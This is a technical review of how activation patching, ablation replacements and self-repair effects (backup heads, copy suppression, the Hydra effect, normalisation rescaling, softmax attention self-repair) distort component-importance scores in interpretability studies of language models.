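Researchers often describe harmful replacements as pushing the model *out of distribution*, into internal states that ordinary text never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can easily happen even when each inserted value is natural. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single neurons can produce a state outside the natural region when that region has nearly any shape other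 than a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

A replacement activation outside the range that natural inputs produce doesn't distort the measured output if later layers don't respond to the direction of the change. The distortion occurs when the replacement activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. In Grant and colleagues' constructed examples, such a pathway can produce exactly the output the researcher predicted, so the experiment appears to succeed for the wrong reason.

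Li and Janson judge a replacement by whether later layers respond to it as if it carried information. They consider the usual objection, that ablation creates unnatural states, too broad. The other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one neuron, so nearly every ablation creates a combination that never occurs naturally. An unnatural state can be harmless by this test, and a natural one, such as the other input's activation in the two-label classifier, can cause spoofing.

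### Noise in the prompt

The clearest experimental evidence on unnatural states comes from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which compared two ways of corrupting prompts. One adds large random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones, turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". After each kind of corruption, Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations to measure the denoising effect.

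On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once was two to five times higher when the prompt was corrupted with noise than when it was corrupted by replacing tokens. On IOI, the two corruptions identified different heads. With noise, the duplicate-token head L0H10 appeared to hurt the model, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

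The name movers' attention suggests why. On clean prompts, these heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing S2 with the other name preserves this pattern but swaps the two names' roles. Under noise, they split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean output of the S-inhibition heads, which normally determines where the name movers attend. This recovered the whole logit difference with replaced tokens but only about half of it with noise. The noise had evidently disrupted the name movers in other ways too.

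Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that noise always inflates scores. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

In Li and Janson's results on factual prompts, hiding the subject with noise instead of a fitted constant made important attention layers look less important and unimportant ones look more important. They hid the subject of each prompt from GPT-2 XL in one of these two ways, then restored the attention layers at the last token, five at a time. The highest recovery by any group of layers was 42.6% of the right answer's lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

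Restoring layers in groups also changes the scores. With noise, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of restoring a group was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, depending on the size of the group. The same thing happens when denoising the AND model, where neither component restores the output alone. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and treating any group result as a joint effect.

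### How much signal an ablation removes

The word "ablation" suggests that the component's signal is gone afterwards. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, calculate how much of it each replacement actually removes. Their prompts come in pairs with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and they ablate neurons whose activation differs between the two. Let *m* be the midpoint of the neuron's two activations, Δ its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the current one, and *v* the replacement. The *dose* is

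λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

At λ = +1, the neuron keeps its clean activation. At λ = 0, its activation is midway between the clean value and its partner's, so it no longer pushes the output towards either answer. At λ = −1, it has its partner's activation, so the signal is reversed. Below −1, the reversed signal is stronger than any in the pair.

Take a dataset of just two pairs. A neuron's activation is 5 on the first true statement and 3 on its false partner, then 4.6 and 4.4 on the second pair, so its mean is 4.25. Ablating the neuron on the true statements gives these doses:

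| Replacement | First pair (*m* = 4, Δ = −2) | Second pair (*m* = 4.5, Δ = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | −45 |
| Mean (4.25) | +0.25 | −2.5 |
| Resample, drawing 5 | +1 | +5 |
| Resample, drawing 3 | −1 | −15 |
| Counterfactual | −1 | −1 |

Only counterfactual ablation gives both pairs the same dose. Zero ablation removes the signal exactly only when the midpoint is zero. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, because the doses on the two members of each pair cancel. The dose on a single prompt can still be large, especially when the neuron barely distinguishes the two versions. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses up to 5.1 in magnitude.

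Resampling changes the signal little when the donor prompt has the same answer and reverses it when the donor has the opposite answer. This is roughly like a fair coin toss between +1 and −1, which has a variance of 1. The measured variances ranged from 1.35 to 2.48. The average score therefore mixes prompts where the signal barely changed with prompts where it changed sign.

Even though counterfactual ablation applies a constant dose, its results need careful interpretation. If the output responds linearly, reversing a signal changes the output twice as much as removing it, because the dose moves from +1 to −1 instead of from +1 to 0. Ahmad and colleagues found that many later components respond roughly linearly within this range, some by counteracting the neuron. Their main evidence comes from one true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With more than two possible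 answers, a replacement no longer has a single dose, because different later components may respond to different parts of the signal.

### How different the two prompts should be

Counterfactual scores also depend on how far the corrupted prompt is from the clean one. The upper limit on the interaction shrinks as the two prompts become more alike, so noising and denoising scores can then differ only slightly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by gradually moving a head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

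The rankings follow the same pattern. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores is 0.509 when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names and 0.919 when it swaps the original names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names is as low as 0.15, so noising and denoising rank components almost independently.

However, high agreement between the two directions doesn't make a close pair the better choice. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by noising with swapped names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26, the size of the hand-built circuit. With three unrelated names (the ABC prompt), one of these heads, L5H5, ranked second. Induction heads help detect a repeated name, and the swapped prompt still contains one, while the ABC prompt doesn't.

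The choice of token to corrupt has a similar effect on denoising. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only S2, they detected at most one of the three name movers, whichever measure of success they used. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They recommend trying several corruptions where the task allows it.

A corrupted prompt can also make a component undetectable under one measure but not another. The negative name movers lower the correct name's logit, so restoring them should lower its probability. But when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, that probability is already about 0.0005 and can barely fall further. Zhang and Nanda detected neither negative name mover by probability on these prompts, but detected both by logit difference, which can keep falling below zero.

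### What to report with each choice

When aligned prompts exist, counterfactual ablation is the best default for comparing components. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens rather than adding noise, and Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer prompt-based replacements to zeros and means. Reports of these scores should include the exact difference between the prompts, the results in both directions, and at least one more corruption that changes something else. Without the additional corruption, a component that scores low when names are swapped but high when they are replaced with unrelated names would look unimportant.

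Researchers who use mean ablation should describe the reference prompts, say how many they used, and say whether they averaged at each position separately. These details also affect tests of finished circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the IOI circuit's score rises with the number of prompts in the average. For resampling, readers need to know how the researchers chose the donor prompts and how much the score varies between draws. If the prompts come in pairs with opposite answers, the doses show whether a large score reflects an important component or an unusually strong intervention. Researchers can calculate the doses using only activations stored during the original runs.

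Zero ablation is appropriate for predicting what happens when someone deletes a component, but using it to explain a behaviour requires a check against another replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation. The check also matters when comparing methods. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods that did well with counterfactual replacements did much worse with zeros.

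Optimal ablation is most useful on ordinary text, where aligned prompts are hard to construct. Researchers who use it should report which loss the constants minimise, which prompts they fitted them on, and how the constants perform on new prompts. The best constant for one component can change when others are ablated too, so ablating a group requires a new fit. Optimal ablation can't be used to calculate the interaction, because that requires a second prompt on which the component actually takes the replacement value. Mean ablation and, in general, zero ablation have the same limitation.

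## Why removing one component shows too little: compensation by the rest of the model

Even with a well-chosen replacement activation, ablation can give an important component a low score, because later components respond to the change and may offset much of the loss. (The softmax inside a single head can hide a loss too, by moving attention weight to other tokens.) In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda measure the compensation as

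self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

For a head that helps the right answer, a positive value means the rest of the model made up for part of the head's lost contribution. A negative value means the ablation also disrupted later components, so the logit fell by more than the head's own contribution. The definition covers only compensation for direct effects, so it can't measure compensation for losing a head that has no direct effect, such as a duplicate-token head.

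### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers in GPT-2 small and ran path patching again. They found that other heads now had large direct effects on the answer, and they called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these closely resemble name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John" and copies it, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John".

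Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also searched for heads that matter more once the name movers are gone, and froze the heads they found at their outputs from the intact model. With the name movers removed and these heads frozen, the logit difference fell sharply. The model's recovery therefore depends on these heads changing their output, and isn't just a sign that the name movers were unimportant.

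### Copy suppression

Some of the repair in IOI comes from the negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, which normally lower the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", but lower it less when the name movers are missing. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1. If ablating the name movers also reduces the negative heads' effect to zero, the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 3, although no head has taken over the name movers' function.

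*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how L10H7 does this. The head finds a predicted token that already appears in the text and suppresses it. For example, given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come again. L10H7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

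They first tested this using the head's weights. They calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten most suppressed. They then built a query from a token's unembedding vector, to imitate a confident prediction of that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the head gave its highest attention score to the same token. Finally, on ordinary web text, they removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

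In IOI, the name movers supply the prediction that L10H7 suppresses. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct effect changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. The calculation covers only attention heads, so it leaves out repair by MLP layers and the final normalisation.

When a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more, and both changes raise the logit difference.

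McDougall and colleagues also tried to identify the signal that the backups respond to. They removed the part of the name movers' output that lies along the unembedding direction for "Mary", but only from the input to later heads' queries. This barely changed most of the backups. The backups must respond to something else that the name movers write, but the study did not establish what it is.

Negative heads can themselves score too low. If L10H7 is ablated, the prediction it would have suppressed reaches L11H10, which then suppresses that prediction more strongly. Ablating L10H7 alone therefore understates how much L10H7 suppresses.

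### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention and MLP layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer at the last token, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured how far that logit fell.

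For most layers and prompts, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two measures were well correlated only in the late layers. The researchers had expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

To find where the compensation came from, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of all the others. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Several MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

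For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in all later layers and compared the total with the ablated layer's direct effect. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. This percentage measures how predictable the compensation is, not how much of the loss it restores. For ablations in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would have an ablation effect of only about 0.3.

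The source of the compensation depends on which layer is ablated. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention layers provided more of the compensation. When they ablated layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less. The strict Hydra effect, in which another attention layer contributes more, is therefore only part of the compensation in this model.

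### MLP neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda traced the MLP response to individual neurons. *Erasure* occurs when a later component responds to an earlier one's output by cancelling part of it. If a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's direct effect is 1, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. This requires the neuron to depend on the head. If some third component caused both outputs, the neuron would still subtract 0.7 after the ablation, and the logit would fall by 1.

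To look for such neurons, Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11, a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. (Pythia is a family of language models of different sizes.) They selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most, and found the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. This neuron usually lowered the right token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The layer as a whole almost always raised that logit, so measuring its total output would have hidden the erasure.

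A few neurons can do a large share of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the strongest repairing neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer also change slightly, and that many of these changes cancel out.

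The neurons that contribute most to the repair differ from prompt to prompt. For L10H11, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most on more than 16% of the selected tokens. A researcher therefore can't correct ablation scores by identifying these neurons once and freezing them in every later experiment.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The final normalisation can offset a loss even if no other component changes its output, because the scale *S* by which it divides the residual stream is proportional to the stream's size. (Researchers can fold its other step, subtracting the mean, into the neighbouring weights.) Let *r* be the final residual stream and *u* the unembedding vector of the right token. Leaving out a constant, we have

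logit = (*r* · *u*) / *S*

Now suppose that we ablate a head whose output reaches only the final residual stream, as in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel. The ablation changes the stream by Δ*h*, and the new stream has the scale *S′*. The new logit is

new logit = (*r* · *u* + Δ*h* · *u*) / *S′*

The first equation gives *r* · *u* = *S* × logit. The change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original scale, is (Δ*h* · *u*) / *S*. Substituting both into the second equation gives

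new logit = (*S*/*S′*) × (logit + change in direct effect)

Subtracting the original logit leaves Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

Suppose that the right token's logit is 15, that the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and that *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just to the head's small share of it.

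This kind of repair happens only if the ablation shrinks the residual stream, so that *S′* is smaller than *S*. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it often does, because components tend to write in similar directions. Removing an output that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, and a replacement output taken from unrelated text is unlikely to restore its length.

They tested this on L11H2 in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 90.7% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.8% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect on that logit had been positive. Only the normalisation could have caused this, because no other component comes after that head.

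The logit difference is less sensitive to rescaling than a single large logit. For the average IOI logit difference of 3.56 and the same ratio of 1.02, the first term is only about 0.07. Researchers who measure a single logit may therefore find much more repair by normalisation than those who measure a logit difference.

### How large and how noisy the repair is on ordinary text

IOI and factual prompts cover only narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda also measured self-repair on the Pile, the text on which the Pythia models were trained. They ran Pythia-1B on one million tokens and replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. For many heads, this changed the correct token's logit less than the head's direct effect predicted. They found the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, although they ran the largest models on fewer tokens.

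Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, and averaging over all text can hide what happens on those tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore also examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, but the amount varied too much from head to head to fit a simple rule such as "the model restores 70% of every late head's direct effect".

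How much the model repairs a single head varies just as much between tokens. In Pythia-410M, the model repairs L22H11 and L20H6 on average, but on some tokens it restores almost nothing. On others it restores more than the head had contributed, so the ablation improves the prediction. L20H14 has substantial direct effects, but its direct effect on a token was not clearly related to the change in logit after ablation.

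This variation makes it hard to say what share of self-repair comes from normalisation. If a head's direct effect on a token is close to zero, dividing by it produces an enormous percentage. Rushing and Nanda therefore used only the top 2% of tokens and capped each percentage between 0 and 100. They found that normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as rough. It could also mean that normalisation more than offset the direct effect on about 30% of tokens and did little on the rest.

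Because repair is usually imperfect, Rushing and Nanda expect ablation to misclassify mainly components near the cut-off.

### Repair in larger models

The best-known examples of self-repair come from GPT-2 small, which may exaggerate the problem for larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI and divided the response into three parts:

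loss in logit difference = direct effect removed − reduced copy suppression − added contribution of other components − rescaling

In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and the normalisation for the remaining 0.14 or so. The copy-suppressing heads subtract only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so reducing their suppression further could add little more repair. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much repair as reduced suppression did.

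They then compared six Pythia models. The ten strongest heads contribute different amounts in different models, so the comparison uses ablations that remove the same direct effect, 0.5 logits, from each one.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Direct effect removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss left after copy suppression weakens | about 0.14 | nearly 0.45 |
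| Final loss in logit difference | about −0.05 (a slight gain) | about 0.38 |

In the smaller model, ablation would make these heads look useless or even slightly harmful, while in the larger one about three-quarters of their direct effect shows up as a loss. Other attention heads also compensated less in the larger model. In a separate comparison with about 0.8 logits removed, after copy suppression weakened, these other heads offset about 80% of the remaining loss in Pythia-410M but only about 9% in Pythia-12B.

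Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models raise the logit difference in favour of the answer too far, and that later layers then correct it. When they measured the logit difference after each layer, it rose above its final value and then fell in the four smaller models, but peaked at the output in the two largest. During training, copy suppression broadly grew and shrank along with the overshoot, but the researchers did not manipulate either one, so the link remains a hypothesis.

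They found the same trend with size in OPT, another family of models, but only for retrieving a name in IOI. McGrath and colleagues measured the 70% in Chinchilla 7B by ablating whole layers on factual prompts. Self-repair can therefore still affect ablation scores in large models.

### Standing opposition or newly recruited backups

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation exists before the ablation. In their view, some components oppose the signal from an important component in the intact model, and weakening that signal weakens their opposition. The term "backup" suggests instead a component that is inactive until another one fails. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, because it only compares the model with the component to the model without it.

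Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They studied four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict. They gave the core different doses λ, from +1 (its clean activation) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (its activation from the opposite statement).

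At each dose, they measured how much 81 later parts of the model contributed to the right verdict. These parts, which they call *directions*, were neurons and individual output directions of heads and MLP layers. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen them because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". To measure a direction's contribution, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the opposite statement, while keeping the core's altered signal in place. They fitted a straight line to the results:

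contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the direction contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a *counterweight*. If γ is positive, it contributes less, and they call it a *relay*.

One neuron in the Mistral model has an own contribution of −0.404 on true statements and a slope of −0.399. According to the fitted line, it lowers the right verdict's margin by about 0.80 in the intact model, by 0.40 when the core is neutral and by almost nothing when the core's signal is reversed. Neutralising the core would therefore appear to trigger 0.40 logits of repair, although the neuron is still lowering the margin, only by less than before.

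Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. At these new doses, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Slopes were steeper for directions whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This supports the claim that the connection is built into the model before any ablation.

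The tests are weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, because the new doses lie between the ones used for fitting. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that any smooth curve might predict them well. Drawing a straight line between the two nearest measured points gave about a quarter of the fitted line's error, and a quadratic curve did better still. The measured responses are also averages over many prompts, and an average can change gradually even if the component switches abruptly on each prompt, as long as the dose at which it switches varies between prompts. Beyond full reversal of the signal, most responses level off and the law no longer holds.

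The second test used IOI in GPT-2 small, with the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Ten heads from the known circuit sit in later layers, where they can respond to changes in the core. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next steepest, which fits its role in copy suppression. Two backups, L10H1 and L10H6, showed no measurable response. The other negative head, L11H10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers changed L10H7 together with the core.

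These results are better evidence for a gradual response than for opposition in every case. Suppose a backup head's own contribution is 0.1 and its slope is −0.1. It contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.1 when the name movers' signal is neutral and 0.2 when it is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues would class this head as a counterweight, but it opposes nothing in the intact model. Gong and colleagues would call it a dormant backup, and both descriptions fit the same line. McDougall and colleagues found that name movers reduce the backups' attention to names, which would also produce a negative slope.

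The dispute is therefore partly about terminology. "Reduced opposition" better describes the Mistral neuron and L10H7, because both push against the right answer in the intact model. "Backup" remains accurate for a head that contributes almost nothing in the intact model but copies the right name after the ablation, even if its response grows smoothly. The evidence for the law comes from one true-or-false task and one small circuit, so it can't show that all self-repair works this way.

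### Why the estimates for normalisation differ

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether rescaling could explain their results. They examined one strongly responding direction in each of three models and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of its response. In half of the cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution the wrong way. Rescaling by a positive factor also cannot turn opposition into support, yet all three directions switched from opposing to supporting at large enough doses.

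Ahmad and colleagues' 4.5% is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because the two percentages measure different things. The 30% is the share of an ablated head's direct effect that rescaling offsets, while the 4.5% is the share of the change in one later direction's contribution that rescaling explains. A rescaling ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but it changes a direction's contribution of −2.86, the clean value for one of the directions Ahmad and colleagues examined, by only about 0.06.

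The interventions also differ in how they affect the length of the residual stream. Removing a head's output usually shortens it. Replacing the core's activation with the one from an opposite statement adds a new signal, which at high doses is larger than the original. In two of the three models, the stream on true statements grew longer as the dose increased. Ahmad and colleagues say that their limit does not apply to experiments that delete a component, for which they recommend holding the normalisation scale fixed.

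Gupta and colleagues' results fall between the two. They deleted heads, as in zero ablation, but measured a logit difference. Rescaling changes a logit difference less than it changes a single large logit. In GPT-2 XL, normalisation supplied about 14% of the repair after they removed ten heads. When they removed more than about 140, it slightly increased the damage.

### Why models repair themselves at all

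Compensation can develop without *dropout*, the training method that Wang and colleagues suspected of causing it. Dropout randomly switches off activations, so a model trained with it benefits from having backup components. DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, and its other components still compensated when one was removed. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training without dropout may have a similar effect if weight updates occasionally break a component and the model benefits from having another that can do the same job. They stress that nobody has tested this.

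In other explanations, repair is a side effect of something useful. McDougall and colleagues found that removing L10H7's direct effect made GPT-2 small underconfident in its predictions, whereas the intact model is slightly overconfident. The head may have developed to restrain overconfidence or to correct careless copying. Either way, the repair would occur because the head suppresses less whenever an earlier head stops copying.

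Rushing and Nanda favour *iterative inference*, the idea that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer refines. If an early head doesn't do a task, the stream still shows that the task is undone, and a later head with the same ability can do it. In support, they report that the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text. The backups start copying names in IOI too if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

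One head in GPT-2 Medium, L21H1, contributes less when Rushing and Nanda add its output back into its input, as if that output signalled that the task was complete. But they also list evidence against iterative inference. The model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads. And a circuit whose heads depend on one another in sequence, like the S-inhibition heads in IOI, is hard to explain as a series of independent improvements to a prediction.

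## How the softmax hides important attention scores

The compensation described so far comes from components later in the model than the ablated one. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025; later retitled *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization*) describes compensation inside a single attention head, which it calls *attention self-repair*. When one attention score falls, the softmax moves the lost weight to other positions. If those positions carry similar information, the head's output barely changes, even when the score mattered a great deal.

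Methods for detecting other kinds of self-repair don't detect this one. Freezing later components at their clean values exposes backup heads, but it doesn't help here because later components have almost no change to respond to. Rushing and Nanda's measure doesn't detect it either, because the head's direct effect barely changes.

### Two positions with the same value

Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores (2, 2, 0) and scalar values (1, 1, 0), and its output is the output of the whole model. Removing a score means setting it to minus infinity, so that its position gets no weight.

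| Scores removed | Attention weights | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0.937 | |
| First | 0, 0.881, 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.056 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.937 |

Removing the first score lowers the output by only about 0.06, because nearly all of its weight goes to the second position, which has the same value. Removing only the second score has the same effect. Removing both lowers the output by 0.94, about eight times the sum of the two separate drops. The two scores behave almost like the inputs of the OR model, so denoising would reveal them, because restoring either one when both are missing raises the output from 0 to 0.88.

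Setting the first position's *value* to zero instead causes a drop of 0.47, because the attention weights don't depend on values and so stay the same. Attention self-repair therefore hides components that influence where a head attends, through its queries and keys, but not components that supply the information the head copies.

Ablation is more likely to underestimate a component that contributes to a key than one that contributes to a query. The key at one position affects only the score for that position, so ablating a component that contributes to it may change one of the two redundant scores and leave the other intact. The head compares the same query with every key, so a component that contributes to the query can raise both scores together. Ablating that component then lowers both scores, and the experiment measures their joint effect. A gradient can underestimate the component in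 either case.

### Why the gradient is small too

Let *a*ⱼ be the attention score for position *j*, *s*ⱼ its attention weight, and *z* the model's output. Let *g*ⱼ = ∂*z*/∂*s*ⱼ be the rate at which the output changes with that weight. It equals the dot product of the value vector at *j* with the gradient of *z* with respect to the head's output.

Raising *a*ⱼ increases the weight on *j* and takes weight from every other position. Differentiating the softmax gives the two rates:

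∂*s*ⱼ/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ(1 − *s*ⱼ)

∂*s*ₖ/∂*a*ⱼ = −*s*ⱼ*s*ₖ, for each other position *k*

By the chain rule, the effect on the output is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by the corresponding *g*:

∂*z*/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ(1 − *s*ⱼ)*g*ⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ *s*ⱼ*s*ₖ*g*ₖ

The first term is what the output gains from more attention to *j*, and the sum is what it loses from less attention elsewhere. Because the weights add up to 1, we can replace 1 − *s*ⱼ by the sum of all the other weights. Collecting terms gives

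∂*z*/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ Σₖ *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

This formula depends only on differences between the *g* values. If two positions contribute equally per unit of attention, moving attention between them changes nothing, however large their contributions are. In the example, the second position adds 0.468 × (1 − 1) = 0 to the sum for the first score, and the third adds 0.063 × (1 − 0) = 0.063. The gradient is 0.468 × 0.063, or about 0.03.

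Proposition 3.1 in the paper by Edin and colleagues covers the general case. The gradient is close to zero when all positions with a weight above some small threshold ε have nearly the same *g*. To see how close, let δ be the largest difference in *g* between any two of these positions, *R* the total weight on all the remaining positions, and *D* the largest difference between *g*ⱼ and the *g* of a remaining position. For a position *j* above the threshold, the formula then gives

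|∂*z*/∂*a*ⱼ| ≤ *s*ⱼ(δ + *RD*)

With ε = 0.1 in the example, δ is 0, *R* is 0.063 and *D* is 1, so the limit is 0.03, which equals the gradient. In a long text, *R* can be large even if each remaining weight is tiny. For example, 500 positions with weights of 0.001 together hold half of the attention, so the gradient needn't vanish.

Softmax gradients can also vanish when one weight is nearly 1 and the rest are nearly 0, which *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats as a problem for training. Removing the dominant score would have a large effect if the other positions had different values, so ablation would measure an effect that the gradient does not capture. In attention self-repair, however, ablating a single score also gives a low estimate of its importance.

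### How often it happens

Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on tasks such as checking a claim against a document. They examined *attention vectors*, meaning all the weights that one head assigns from one position, and selected them in three steps:

1. Rank all attention weights in the model by *g*ⱼ*s*ⱼ, the position's contribution to the output, and keep the vectors that contain at least one weight in the top 1%.
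2. Of these, keep the vectors in which at least two positions have a weight above 0.01.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of *g* across those positions, divide it by the mean, and count the vector as an instance of self-repair if the result is below 0.1.

Edin and colleagues found averages of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, which are small shares of all attention vectors. Llama-3.2 1B has 512 heads, so a typical 336-token input from FEVER, the fact-checking dataset they used, contains about 172,000 vectors. But most of these vectors contain no weight in the top 1%, so they matter less for explaining the output.

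The three-variable example would fail this test, because its third position has a weight of 0.063 and a different *g*. With scores of (5, 5, 0), the third weight drops to 0.003 and the example passes. The problem is then more severe, because removing one of the large scores lowers the output by only 0.003, while removing both lowers it by 0.997.

A vector can have similar *g* values without hiding anything important. If every position had the same value, the vector would pass the test, but changing its scores could not affect the output. Edin and colleagues therefore removed the two largest scores in each selected vector, first separately and then together. Removing both generally had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, as with the inputs of an OR gate.

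This result doesn't depend entirely on the selection rule. The first version of the paper used vectors in which several positions contributed substantially, without requiring similar *g* values, and the joint effect was still consistently larger. Later repeats of the test used three scores instead of two, and cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.2 in the third step. The higher cut-off added instances with less self-repair, as the formula predicts.

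They measured each effect as the change in Σₖ *g*ₖ*s*ₖ, with the *g* values held fixed, instead of running the rest of the model. Later components could not compensate, so any gap between the joint and single effects must come from the softmax. The experiment therefore measures the change in the head's own contribution, which may differ from the change in the model's final answer.

### A softer softmax in the backward pass

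To correct the gradient, Edin and colleagues use *temperature-adjusted softmax gradients* (TSG). Dividing the attention scores by a temperature *T* greater than 1 before the softmax makes the weights more even. TSG doesn't change the forward pass, so the model's predictions and the *g* values come from its normal computation. In the backward pass, it replaces the original weights in the gradient formula with weights recomputed at *T* = 2. Positions that had little weight now have more, and if their values differ from those of the dominant positions, the terms in the formula no longer cancel.

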